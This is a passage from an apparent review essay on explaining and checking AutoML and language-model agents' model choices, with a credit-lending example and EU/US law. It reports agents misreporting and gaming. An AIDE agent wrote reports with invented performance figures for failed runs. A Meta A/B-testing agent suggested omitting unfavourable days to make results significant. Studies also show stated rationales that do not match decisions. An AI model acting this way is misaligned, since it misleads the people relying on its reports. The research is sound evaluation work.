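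The claim that the configuration is the best of the 100 takes more work to check. Fok and Weld describe a similar difficulty in checking which of a maze's three exits is closest. They expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, not just to one. Similarly, the data scientist would have to compare the recommended configuration with the other 99, or at least with those that came close. However, the lender needs only a configuration that is good enough to use.

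Rerunning a comparison can also repeat its faults. If the table contains the number of reminder letters, the model that uses this column will win every time. Later loans won't necessarily expose the problem, because by the time the lender knows who repaid, the records for those loans will also contain reminder letters. The data scientist has to test the model on the records as they stood when each person applied.

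A chart of the model's most important inputs lets the lender verify much less. It may reveal a serious flaw, such as heavy reliance on debt-collection calls, just as a route through a wall reveals a mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But a chart full of sensible inputs doesn't show that the model predicts well, any more than sensible-looking highlights show that a review is positive. A chart of the most important hyperparameters lets the lender verify even less, because it only divides the recorded gain among the hyperparameters. A script that reruns the comparison on suitable data would be more useful to the lender than either chart.

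Fok and Weld limit their thesis to decisions about individual cases. They think explanations may be more useful for developing and auditing models. Choosing a model is closer to an audit, so faithfulness matters again. Someone checking a route through a maze doesn't need to know how the AI found it, but a lender that will use a model on future applications needs to know what its predictions depend on.

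### From one prediction to thousands

Most of these experiments used short tasks. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, participants spent about 17 seconds on each beer or book review and about a minute on each logic question. Participants were mainly paid volunteers from online platforms, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how a data scientist would use an explanation over several days, when they could consult colleagues and run more tests.

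The consequences also differ. A participant who accepts wrong advice about a hotel review gets one answer wrong, but a lender that processes 10,000 applications a year makes 300 more mistakes a year if it switches to a model that is three percentage points less accurate. Those mistakes may mostly affect one kind of applicant, such as the self-employed. The participants who judged beer and book reviews learned after each answer whether they had been right, but the lender may have to wait a year or more to see whether its borrowers repay or default.

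Even so, people choosing a model won't necessarily rely on advice more blindly than the participants did. A 50-cent bonus was enough to make people check mazes more carefully, and a lender has far more at stake. It can also spread the cost of a thorough check over thousands of loans. But the check requires someone who knows what to look for, and an organization may use AutoML because it has no such person.

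The results apply more directly to the loan officers who use the model afterwards, since they receive one recommendation at a time. But Schemmer and colleagues gave people wrong advice half the time, whereas a model that is correct on 86% of loans gives an officer wrong advice on about one application in seven. After a long run of good recommendations, the officer may be less ready to question a bad one.

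## Tests of the reasons that language-model agents give for their models

In most of the AutoML tools described so far, one program runs the search and another calculates an explanation from the search records. A language model can both design the pipeline and write the reasons for it, in sentences that a loan officer can read without knowing what a Shapley value is. For the lender, the reasons might be that income predicts repayment, that decision trees suit the data because the relationships are not linear, and that a low learning rate prevents overfitting.

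These reasons are hard to judge because a competent data scientist could have given any of them. A Shapley value follows from the scores by a fixed formula, so anyone with the records can recalculate it. But a language model has learned from many texts in which people explain why they chose decision trees, so it could write the same explanation whether or not the shape of the data affected its choice.

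Developers often consider a system interpretable because it gives readable reasons. For example, *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a tuning system as more interpretable because its reasons refer to the model and the data instead of only citing earlier errors. Such reasons are more informative if they are true. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 AutoML agents and found that every evaluation relied on the final model's performance. None systematically assessed whether the agent's individual decisions, or the reasoning behind them, were sound.

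### Reasoning sorted into patterns

Hu and colleagues studied the reasoning of their universal searcher, the language model they trained to write out its reasoning before picking a configuration. The searcher receives each configuration as a string of digits, one for each design choice, which lets it work on images, speech or any other kind of data. Its reasons are therefore about digits, for instance that strings with a certain digit in a certain position tend to score well.

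They collected 2,500 search steps on each of two tasks and had another language model sort the reasoning into six patterns. Early in a search, the searcher mostly wrote about making small changes to a configuration that had already done well. Later, it wrote more about keeping a good digit in its position if the task was image classification, and more about combinations of digits if it was image generation.

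Hu and colleagues treat interpretability as a description of which reasons the searcher writes and how those reasons change during the search. The description is a plausible account of a sensible strategy, but they did not test whether the written reasons determined the picks. They could have altered the reasoning and checked whether the searcher's picks changed.

The language model that wrote the reasons also didn't run the main searches. Writing out reasoning is slow, so a different model, which gave no reasons, ran them. Hu and colleagues call the reasoning model a "faithful proxy" for the other model because the two performed equally well. On one benchmark, the configurations the two models found reached 73.13% and 72.96% accuracy. But equal performance is weak evidence that the models chose configurations for the same reasons, just as equally accurate lending models can rely on different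 inputs.

Du and colleagues built an automatic checker that uses fixed rules and a second language model to compare an agent's reasoning with its logs and code. They tested it on 60 short passages, 12 of them sound and 48 with different kinds of error, and it classified 75% correctly. It detected 11 of the 12 logical contradictions, but only 6 of the 12 passages in which the reasoning didn't match the action. The language models involved were old by late 2026, and newer ones might do better. But even a rationale that is coherent and agrees with the logs can be wrong about the data, and only an experiment on the pipeline would show that.

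### Contradicting each reason and retraining

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, describe such an experiment. Their program splits an agent's rationale into separate claims. For each claim, it changes the pipeline to contradict that claim, keeps everything else the same, retrains the pipeline and measures how far performance falls. The program removes a feature if the agent called it important, substitutes another type of model if the agent gave a reason for the type, and changes a hyperparameter's value if the agent gave a reason for the value.

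The Rationale Consistency Score is the average fall:

RCS(P) = (1/n) Σ max(0, Q(P) − Q(P¬C)),

where n is the number of claims, the sum runs over all of them, Q(P) is the performance of the pipeline P, and P¬C is the pipeline changed to contradict claim C.

Suppose an agent's pipeline for the lender has an accuracy of 0.80, and the agent gave the three reasons above. Accuracy falls to 0.74 without income and to 0.79 with a linear model in place of the trees, and it stays at 0.80 with a higher learning rate. The score is

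(0.06 + 0.01 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.023.

The separate falls in performance are more informative than the average. Income clearly matters, but the case for trees is weak, because a fall of 0.01 is only two of the lender's 200 validation loans. The learning rate made no difference. The result also depends on what the program substitutes. If it replaced trees with a very poor type of model, any reason for choosing trees would look good. Because the formula counts a rise in performance as zero, a claim for a choice that made the pipeline worse gets the same score as a claim for one that had no effect.

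A zero doesn't prove that the pipeline ignores a feature, either, because the retrained model may get the same information from another column.

Lee and colleagues applied the score to an agent that designed pipelines for six datasets. The agent's objective was accuracy alone in one version of the search and accuracy plus a small bonus for the score in the other. The table shows averages over three runs, measured on test data that the search never used.

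| Dataset | Accuracy, with bonus | Accuracy, without | RCS, with bonus | RCS, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Breast-cancer recurrence | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Madelon (artificial data) | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.109 | 0.146 |
| Product descriptions | 0.675 | 0.794 | 0.056 | 0.163 |
| Butterfly photographs | 0.189 | 0.175 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
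| Electricity prices | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The bonus seems to have more than doubled the score on the credit records, but this could easily be chance. When Lee and colleagues ran one identical set-up twice, the score on one dataset was 2.7 times as high the second time. The only difference too large to explain this way was on the product descriptions, where both accuracy and the score were lower with the bonus. On all six datasets the bonus was tiny compared with the differences in accuracy between pipelines, so the comparison is little evidence of what a larger bonus would do. A check of this kind is also less useful when the agent can optimize against it.

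In their runs where the score played no part in the objective, contradicting an agent's claim lowered accuracy in 42% to 68% of the tests, depending on the dataset. The remaining 32% to 58% of the tested claims made no measurable difference. These results may overstate how often an agent's reasons hold up, because on the credit records, getting one more validation case wrong was enough to count as a drop in accuracy.

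The scores in the table aren't exactly averages of lost accuracy. The program amplifies large falls, limits the falls for pipelines with ten features or fewer, and removes several features at once when the agent names three or more. All the results come from one language model and one research team's own agent.

A reason can score highly on this test even when the feature it cites won't help with new cases. Suppose the agent tells the lender that the number of debt-collection calls predicts default. Removing that column might lower accuracy on the validation loans from 95% to 86%, a larger drop than removing any feature known at the time of application would cause. The agent's claim is true of the pipeline, but the column will be useless for new applicants because the calls start only after a borrower misses payments.

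### Whether the reason caused the choice

The score shows whether a reason matters to the pipeline's performance. It can't show whether the reason led the agent to its choice.

Suppose the agent nearly always writes pipelines with decision trees, because most of the code it learned from did so, and then adds that trees suit the lender's data. If a linear model does worse, the claim passes the test, although the agent would have chosen trees regardless of the data. A claim can also fail the test even though it gives the agent's real reason. The agent might include postcodes because it expects them to predict default, and say so. If they turn out to be useless, the claim scores zero.

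A good score is therefore closer to a justification than to an explanation. It is evidence that a feature or setting contributes to the validation score, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. For a finished pipeline, that may be more useful to the lender than knowing what caused the agent's choice. The causes matter more when the lender wants to predict what the agent will do next time.

To find what caused an agent's choice, researchers have to change something about the decision and see whether the choice changes. Several experiments have done this, though not with pipelines. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) replaced part of an agent's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision. This shifted the agent's preference between actions, but the shift was smaller once the agent strongly favoured one. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), an agent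 chose between two actions in simulated household tasks. It chose correctly 86.5% of the time when it wrote a rationale first and 80.75% of the time without one. When researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale, the agent's accuracy fell to 50.75%, compared with 2.25% for the model before training.

Reasoning that a model writes before it chooses can therefore strongly affect the choice, but it may not mention everything that affected the choice. A rationale that the lender requests after the agent has delivered its pipeline can't have affected the choice, so at best it is an accurate report of why the agent made it.

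Rastogi (2026) tested reasons of this second kind in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Language models answered questions, such as which of two films had the director who died later, by choosing from a list of candidates with short profiles. They then named a candidate they had ruled out and a fact missing from its profile, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence with that fact to the profile and asked the question again. If the fact's absence was the obstacle, adding it should make the model more likely to choose that candidate. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

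In about 380 comparisons with three models, the model switched to the candidate only when given the missing fact in 25 cases and only when given the irrelevant sentence in 7. That suggests that some stated reasons mattered, although in most cases neither sentence changed the choice. With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. In another part of the study, adding an irrelevant sentence to a candidate's profile was more likely to make the model choose that candidate if the model had ruled the candidate out than if it hadn't mentioned them.

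Rastogi concludes that it is "still unknown" whether the stated reason caused the original decision. About a third of the specific objections were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The models were mostly small, but the finding is a good reason to check a rationale against the data before testing anything subtler about it.

### Predicting what a model will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that if an explanation reports how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 language models make yes-or-no judgements, most of them about people described in a few facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each model also explained its answers. Other language models, acting as observers, then predicted the model's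 answer for a case that differed in at most two facts, with and without reading the explanation.

Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations eliminate 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, of their mistakes. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, this gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%, depending on the model. So every model's explanations were informative on average, and those of the best models eliminated about a third of the observers' mistakes.

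Mayne and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the explanations came from the models themselves by replacing each one with an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that they contain some information an unrelated model lacks. But the replacements still achieved gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. About nine-tenths of the benefit could therefore come from a model that had no access to how the original decision was made.

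Although the explanations helped on average, between 5% and 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve despite that principle. The average gain on such dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% for predictions of diabetes. Loan decisions look more like the diabetes task, but they too involve facts, such as a postcode, that a model might use without mentioning.

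*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that language models explain their own answers faithfully. First, the models have no access to the process that produces their answers, and they write explanations in the same way as any other text. Second, asking for an explanation can change the answer. Third, models tend to write what pleases the reader or to invent facts, so they can defend a wrong answer coherently.

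The results of Mayne and colleagues weaken the claim about access only slightly, because a model's own explanations had a small advantage. They don't affect the worry about coherent defences, because an explanation can help predict a model's answers and still persuade people that a wrong answer is right.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticize tests that delete part of the input and see whether the answer changes, as many do. A language model may change its answer between identical runs or because of a missing comma, and it may fill the gap from general knowledge. Random variation can't explain most of the shortfall that Mayne and colleagues found. For one model, they estimated that the gain could have reached 91% despite the variation, but it was 35%. The Rationale Consistency Score largely avoids the problem of general knowledge because it uses an ordinary model retrained without one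 column of the table, and that model has no information about borrowers except what is in the table.

Training can make explanations more faithful, at least for influences that the trainers have chosen. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added a word or a hint to questions, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. They then rewarded two small language models for mentioning the addition when it had changed their answer and for leaving it out when it had not. They measured faithfulness as a correlation, which would be 1 if the explanations always did this.

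Before training, the correlation was close to zero, so readers could learn almost nothing about whether a hint had mattered from whether the explanation mentioned it. After training, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.66, and reached 0.69 on questions from datasets not used in training. The upper figures are less certain because the paper gives identical results for hints under two training methods. When the researchers trained a model on one kind of addition and tested it on the other, the correlation was at most 0.18. They also determined which additions mattered before training began, and part of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers.

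The weak transfer is the main problem for the lender. Even if developers trained an agent to admit when a user's hint influenced its choice of model, the lender would have little assurance that the agent would also admit to being influenced by column order or by a habit of choosing tree-based models.

The lender could adapt the method of Mayne and colleagues to its own agent without any training. If the agent writes that it chose a simple model because there are only 1,000 records, the lender can give it a table with 50,000 and see whether it chooses a different model. If the agent designs the same pipeline again, the size of the table was probably not the reason.

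### Agents told to be fair

Another way to test an agent is to ignore its reasons, tell it what the model must achieve and measure whether the model does. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested two agents, AIDE and MLZero, this way. Each agent was told to build a model that recognizes skin cancer in photographs and works equally well on light and dark skin.

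Each agent worked seven times on each of four instructions. The first was a dermatologist's plain request for a model, with no mention of fairness. The second added that the agent should be fair towards skin tone. The third added a request for the smallest possible gap in AUROC between light and dark skin without loss of overall performance. The fourth also included suggested techniques, such as giving some groups more weight in training. Richter and colleagues then tested the pipelines on 656 separate images, balanced between light and dark skin.

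None of the fairness instructions made the models fairer. The agents' pipelines were less accurate and less fair than those written by experts, and had an AUROC at least ten points below that of a panel of dermatologists.

The agents' code shows how far they followed the instructions. When told only to be fair, AIDE never read the column with the patients' skin tones. When given the target for the gap, three of its seven pipelines measured fairness and tried to improve it, and with the suggested techniques all seven did. These steps didn't help. The models often did little better than guessing on the darkest skin, even when the pipelines gave those images more weight. When asked for fairness, MLZero gave more weight to one of the diagnoses, which has nothing to do with skin tone.

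If AIDE had written that it reweighted the images to make the model fair, the statement would have described its code accurately, and a reader who checked the code would have found the reweighting. Only the results for each group show that the model was not fair.

This test covered only one task. Its agents ran on language models from 2025, so newer agents may do better. In LeakBench, the test with leaking columns, the newest agents obeyed an instruction about the time of prediction that older ones often ignored. But leaving out a column is much easier than making a model equally accurate for everyone, so an agent that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

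Richter and colleagues also found a more basic failure, in which AIDE wrote final reports on runs where no pipeline had worked. These reports contained summaries and invented performance figures. The runs had failed because of a bug in AIDE, which the researchers later fixed. A lender who received such a report could have spent hours considering the reasons for a model that had never made a prediction. Running the agent's script on a few hundred old loans would have exposed the problem at once.

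## Reports from practice

Many people who use AutoML at work check its models by running them, but they also ask for explanations. Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin, Wu and colleagues (*Whither AutoML?*, 2021) interviewed 16 users whose work included credit scoring, fraud detection and drug research. The users rated their tools about 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use but just under 3 for transparency, which scored lowest.

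Six of the 16, including the one who worked on credit scoring, went back to building models by hand when a lot depended on the result. They said they had to be able to justify the choice of model and settings and explain how the model reached its predictions.

More information about the search would not necessarily have changed their minds. One of the six, a researcher who used AutoML to find brand logos in images, considered the tool fully transparent because it logged every run and showed the design of every network. But the designs were so unconventional that the researcher had "no idea" what they were doing and would not put one into production based on one good run. Xin and colleagues conclude that in such work people need hands-on control as well as transparency.

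They didn't test whether the hand-built models were any better. In one biomedical researcher's experience, AutoML sometimes found models that the researcher would never have tried and that beat the conventional choices, but on another problem a simple linear method did better than AutoML's complicated pipeline.

Other participants had problems that an explanation of the search would not have solved. One team's tool reported 94% accuracy, but the team got much lower accuracy when running the model themselves and eventually gave up on AutoML. A data scientist at a travel company complained that the tool detected leakage only when a column's correlation with the outcome was about 99.99%. In the lender's validation data, the correlation between default and having received a debt-collection call is 0.87, so such a tool would not flag that column.

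### How users check a recommendation

Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 AutoML users in the summer of 2022 for *AutoML in The Wild* (2023). Two called AutoML a "double black-box". Participants had worked out their own checks. One looked at how the training, validation and test scores changed during training and trusted the results if the curves made sense. Another compared the results of several searches.

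A software engineer in finance compared AutoML's credit scores with those of the company's existing model and became suspicious if they differed a lot. This check can catch a serious fault, but it favours models that repeat the old one's mistakes. A new model that agreed with the lender's default model on all 200 validation loans would pass but be no improvement. The recommended model has to disagree with the default on at least 12 loans to get 12 more right. A big difference is therefore a reason to look at the loans where the models disagree, but not enough to reject the new model.

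One participant's tool reported only precision, which for the lender could mean the share of approved applicants who repay. A model that approved only ten very safe applicants would probably score 100%.

Some participants wanted explanations mainly for other people. Six made their own charts, in several cases because the built-in ones were unsuitable for clients. The engineer in finance said that charts for clients had to look professional and contain little text. Another participant gave clients few technical details, both to avoid confusing them and to prevent anyone from copying the idea. Such explanations may persuade clients without giving them any way to judge the model. Data scientists may not find charts very useful themselves. Sun and colleagues cite *Fits and Starts* (2021), a study of AutoML in companies, as finding that participants made limited use of visualizations because they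 saw little benefit in them.

Several people avoided AutoML in high-stakes areas such as healthcare. One said that critical decisions still needed people "because these tools cannot take responsibility". Unlike a higher validation score, an explanation might meet that objection if it enabled the person making the decision to take responsibility for it, as Baum and colleagues argue.

Both sets of interviews took place before language-model agents were common. More recent evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption* (2025) surveyed practitioners about tools that analyse records of running software. Their most common priority, shared by 77.5%, was the quality of the results and trust in them. Two thirds preferred semi-automated tools and a fifth preferred fully automated ones. The paper interprets this as a demand for transparency, but people might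 also prefer semi-automated tools because they want to stay in control. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) cites interviews in which software practitioners reported productivity gains from AI but still saw a need for human oversight.

### Which questions the software answers

Paterakis and colleagues compiled 112 questions that users might ask about a model and how it was built, then checked 23 software tools to see which of the questions they could answer. Fourteen of the tools were general explanation tools and nine were AutoML systems.

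Nineteen of the questions are about the learning process, such as how the search moved through the space of configurations, which hyperparameters mattered most and whether any errors occurred. The survey found that commercial and open-source AutoML systems generally explain this process poorly, although they carry out the search themselves.

Another eleven questions are about how the analysis was set up. None of the 14 explanation tools answered any of these, which is not surprising, since such tools usually start from a finished model. Commercial AutoML products did better:

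| Question about the set-up | Commercial AutoML products that answer it, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| What type of problem is this? | 4 |
| Which performance measure will the system optimize? | 4 |
| Which algorithms will it try at each step, and why? | 3 |
| Which validation method did it select, and why? | 2 |
| Why does this performance measure suit the problem? | 2 |
| Does the measure match the business goals? | 0 |
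| What counts as success? | 0 |

The lender most needs answers to the last two questions. Its system recommended a configuration that made 28 errors over one that made 32, although the 28 errors cost more money. Someone at the lender has to notice this, because the software doesn't account for the cost of a loan default unless someone enters it.

The survey records whether a product gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct or helps anyone. Three of its five authors also work for JADBio, whose product is one of the four commercial ones and ties with Amazon's for the most set-up questions answered. None of the 112 questions covers when each column in the data is filled in, although checking this caught every leak in the main LeakBench tests.

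### The call for human-centred AutoML

Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that AutoML researchers have concentrated on accuracy and speed and neglected the people who use the systems. They want more transparent systems that users can customize and redirect during a project. They expect such systems to produce better models and leave users less dependent on software they don't understand. The paper is a statement of position, supported mostly by earlier studies, including the two sets of interviews.

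The interviews support much of Lindauer and colleagues' argument. Participants in both studies complained that they couldn't adapt their tools enough, and many combined AutoML with their own knowledge of the field. Lindauer and colleagues also say that different users need different explanations, with domain experts caring mostly about the final model and machine-learning researchers more about the search. That fits the interviews by Sun and colleagues, where the two people who tracked the search process were a machine-learning engineer and a machine-learning researcher.

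More customization is not always useful. One person interviewed by Xin and colleagues realized during the conversation that they did not need the extra options they had been asking for, and another felt overwhelmed by the number of hyperparameters they could change.

The claim about transparency fits the interviews least well. Lindauer and colleagues call transparency an important source of trust and say that a lack of interpretability led participants to build models by hand. But the researcher with the brand logos could see everything and still did so. Lindauer and colleagues also count greater trust as a benefit, because people won't adopt systems they distrust, but they warn that users with little knowledge of machine learning tend to trust automated recommendations too much. An explanation that increases trust could make that problem worse. Lindauer and colleagues hope that explanations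 will instead help these users understand what the system has done. This is possible, but the interviews don't test it.

### Live tests at Meta

Two 2026 reports from teams at Meta describe a different basis for relying on automated work. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) had language-model agents improve a model that ranks search suggestions in a system that handles over a billion requests a day. In each round, the agents wrote about seven changes to the model and trained a separate candidate with each one. They also trained a "variance probe" to show how much randomness in training moves the score. They accepted a candidate only if its prediction error was at least 0.0005 lower than the probe's.

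In 31 days the agents completed 1,097 candidates and accepted 325. Many of these acceptances could be due to luck, because the team set the threshold at the average difference between past probe runs. If this means the average size of the difference between two identical runs, and the differences follow a normal distribution, a useless change would pass about 21% of the time, and 1,097 useless changes would produce about 230 acceptances. Li and colleagues accordingly say that the 325 acceptances should count only as "search decisions". Some accepted changes made the model worse, and the agents reversed one of them only after 18 more experiments.

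The final model's error was 0.0224 lower than the original's, about 45 times the threshold. That is far too much to attribute to randomness in training, but the agents had compared more than a thousand candidates on the same evaluation data, so part of the gain might not carry over to new searches. The team therefore ran a live experiment for more than a week, giving some users the new model and others the existing one. Search volume was 0.23% higher with the new model (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%).

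The live test also showed that results took longer to appear on the screen. The agents could not have taken this delay into account, because their objective measured only prediction quality. An earlier version of the system had a worse problem. It optimized a measure of how well the model predicted clicks, which gave too much credit for easy cases, and its improvements didn't reliably carry over to live use. Engineers replaced the measure with one that had agreed better with the results of past live experiments.

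The system keeps a kind of explanation for every candidate by storing the agent's hypothesis, the code, the training run and the scores, so engineers can trace any result to its source. But it accepts a candidate based on its score, whether or not the hypothesis was right.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Live experiments can mislead too, if people choose how to analyse them after seeing the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. The agent chooses which analyses to run, but tested code calculates every number. A separate program rejects any formal report that has an empty section or a table it can't trace to one of those calculations. When the agent answered questions on a forum without these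 constraints, its answers were correct noticeably less often.

Correct calculations can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In some sessions, the agent suggested ways to make a disappointing result look significant, such as leaving out unfavourable days. An agent can also check 20 independent measures in seconds. If the change being tested has no effect and each measure has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Daley and colleagues now audit sessions for this, and say that decisions to launch a product should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment starts.

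They put no such limits on looking for faults. When one measure behaved strangely, the agent found the cause in ten minutes. The system was counting some data twice on days when versions of the experiment changed. They estimate the investigation would otherwise have taken a day. The explanation was clearly useful, and people could check it against the data.

They argue that trust comes from the constraints around a model and not from its capability alone. This view is close to Durán's computational reliabilism, which also bases justification on evidence of reliability.

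### Why the lender can't simply copy Meta

The interviewees asked for explanations, while the teams at Meta relied mainly on measured outcomes. The difference is partly due to circumstances, because the interviewees also used outcomes when they had them. The biomedical researcher, for instance, persuaded colleagues to accept AutoML by showing them that standard models performed worse.

Meta can learn within about a week how a new ranking model affects a huge number of searches, and a bad search suggestion does little harm. If 10% of the loans approved by the lender's old model default and 9% of those approved by the new one do, the lender would need about 13,500 loans approved by each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 10,000 applications a year, that would take more than two and a half years, plus the time borrowers take to repay. The lender has to decide long before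 then, and in the meantime an explanation that exposes the new model's reliance on debt-collection calls could prevent serious losses.

The reports from Meta are also hard to generalize from. Companies choose what to publish, and a team whose agents achieved nothing has little reason to write about it. The 0.23% gain is probably real, since a useless change would do that well only about once in 750 tests. But readers can't tell how many other campaigns failed, and the team has not disclosed the full data split or model settings that outsiders would need to repeat this campaign. The live test had a control group for the model but not for the method used to build it, and engineers with the same computing budget, about 360,000 hours on graphics processors, might have done as well or better. Meta also didn't compare teams that had explanations with teams that didn't.

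The interviews also leave open whether the six participants who rebuilt their models by hand were right to do so. Finding out would have required testing the hand-built and automated models on the same later cases. More than half of the participants in each study came through personal connections or word of mouth, and participants described their own habits, which nobody observed.

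## What the law asks of an automated decision

Whatever a lender's reasons for using a model, the loan applicants it refuses may be entitled to an explanation under European or US law. These laws show what society demands of lenders, but they are not evidence that the explanations work.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

In the European Union, the duty to explain comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases the person can still state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

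The main question in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) was what counts as meaningful. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

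An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. So that she could check this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that people may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. However, an agency can't refuse to explain a calculation just because it is complicated. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

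The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the agency gave CK one result by weighting her data equally and gave the phone company another, it must explain how it reached the result it gave the phone company. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and without something like it an applicant may be unable to check whether an explanation is faithful. The data protection authority or a court may be able to check, because an agency that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to one of them, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

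The agency has to explain how the refusal came about so that the applicant can challenge it, but it does not have to show that the refusal was acceptable. A feature attribution could meet this standard if it is faithful and somebody puts it into plain words, since "Income: −0.12" would hardly be enough. A Shapley value also doesn't supply the information that the Court suggested, because it doesn't show whether a different income would have changed the result.

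### Newer rules on credit and AI

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court read this broadly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* explains that a score counts as a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. So the rule still applies when an officer approves whatever a credit agency's score favours.

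The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers more cases because its protections apply whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The lender would owe an explanation even if its officer considered every application carefully. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* lists the applicant's rights to human intervention, to a clear explanation of the assessment, to express a view, and to a review of both the assessment and the decision.

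The directive also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about the applicant's finances, in proportion to the size and risk of the loan, and bars them from using data from social networks. These rules concern whether the decision is acceptable, however well the lender explains it. A faithful attribution could reveal a breach, for instance by showing that the model relied on the applicant's online contacts, but it couldn't show that the information was accurate or proportionate.

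The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that supply these systems will have to give lenders the information they need to interpret the output. An attribution might be part of that information, but an officer also needs to know when the model tends to be wrong. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For private lenders, they will cover systems in use before that date only if the design later changes significantly. A lender that reruns its AutoML search every year would have to work out whether each new model counts as a significant design change.

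Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is not among the postponed articles in the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't yet apply, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. This uncertainty probably matters little for credit, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence.

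In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must name the principal reasons, such as high debts relative to income, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. A feature attribution provides something close to this, and a lender could list the inputs that lowered the score most as its reasons.

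But the order of that list may depend on the comparison. Suppose an applicant's income lowers their score by 10 points compared with the average approved applicant, but by only 2 points compared with the average of all applicants. Their debts lower it by 6 points in either comparison. Income is then the main reason in the first comparison and debt in the second. Both lists are faithful, but they could lead the applicant to take different steps.

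| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the information must cover | Is a feature attribution enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | How the output arose | Perhaps, if faithful and in plain words |
| Consumer Credit Directive | National rules due since 20 November 2026 | How the assessment arose; separate limits on acceptable information | For the explanation, perhaps; for the limits, no |
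| AI Act, information for lenders | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | How to interpret the output | No, but it could help |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Effect before December 2027 unclear | How the decision arose, including the system's role | No, because it leaves out the system's role |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force | Which factors led to the refusal | Often, if faithful and specific |

An applicant would not learn from any of these explanations why the lender chose this model over others. The second-ranked model, which scored almost the same as the chosen one, would have decided one application in eight differently. A refusal letter can be accurate, specific and easy to understand without mentioning that the second-ranked model would have approved the loan.

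### Reasons that an applicant can argue with

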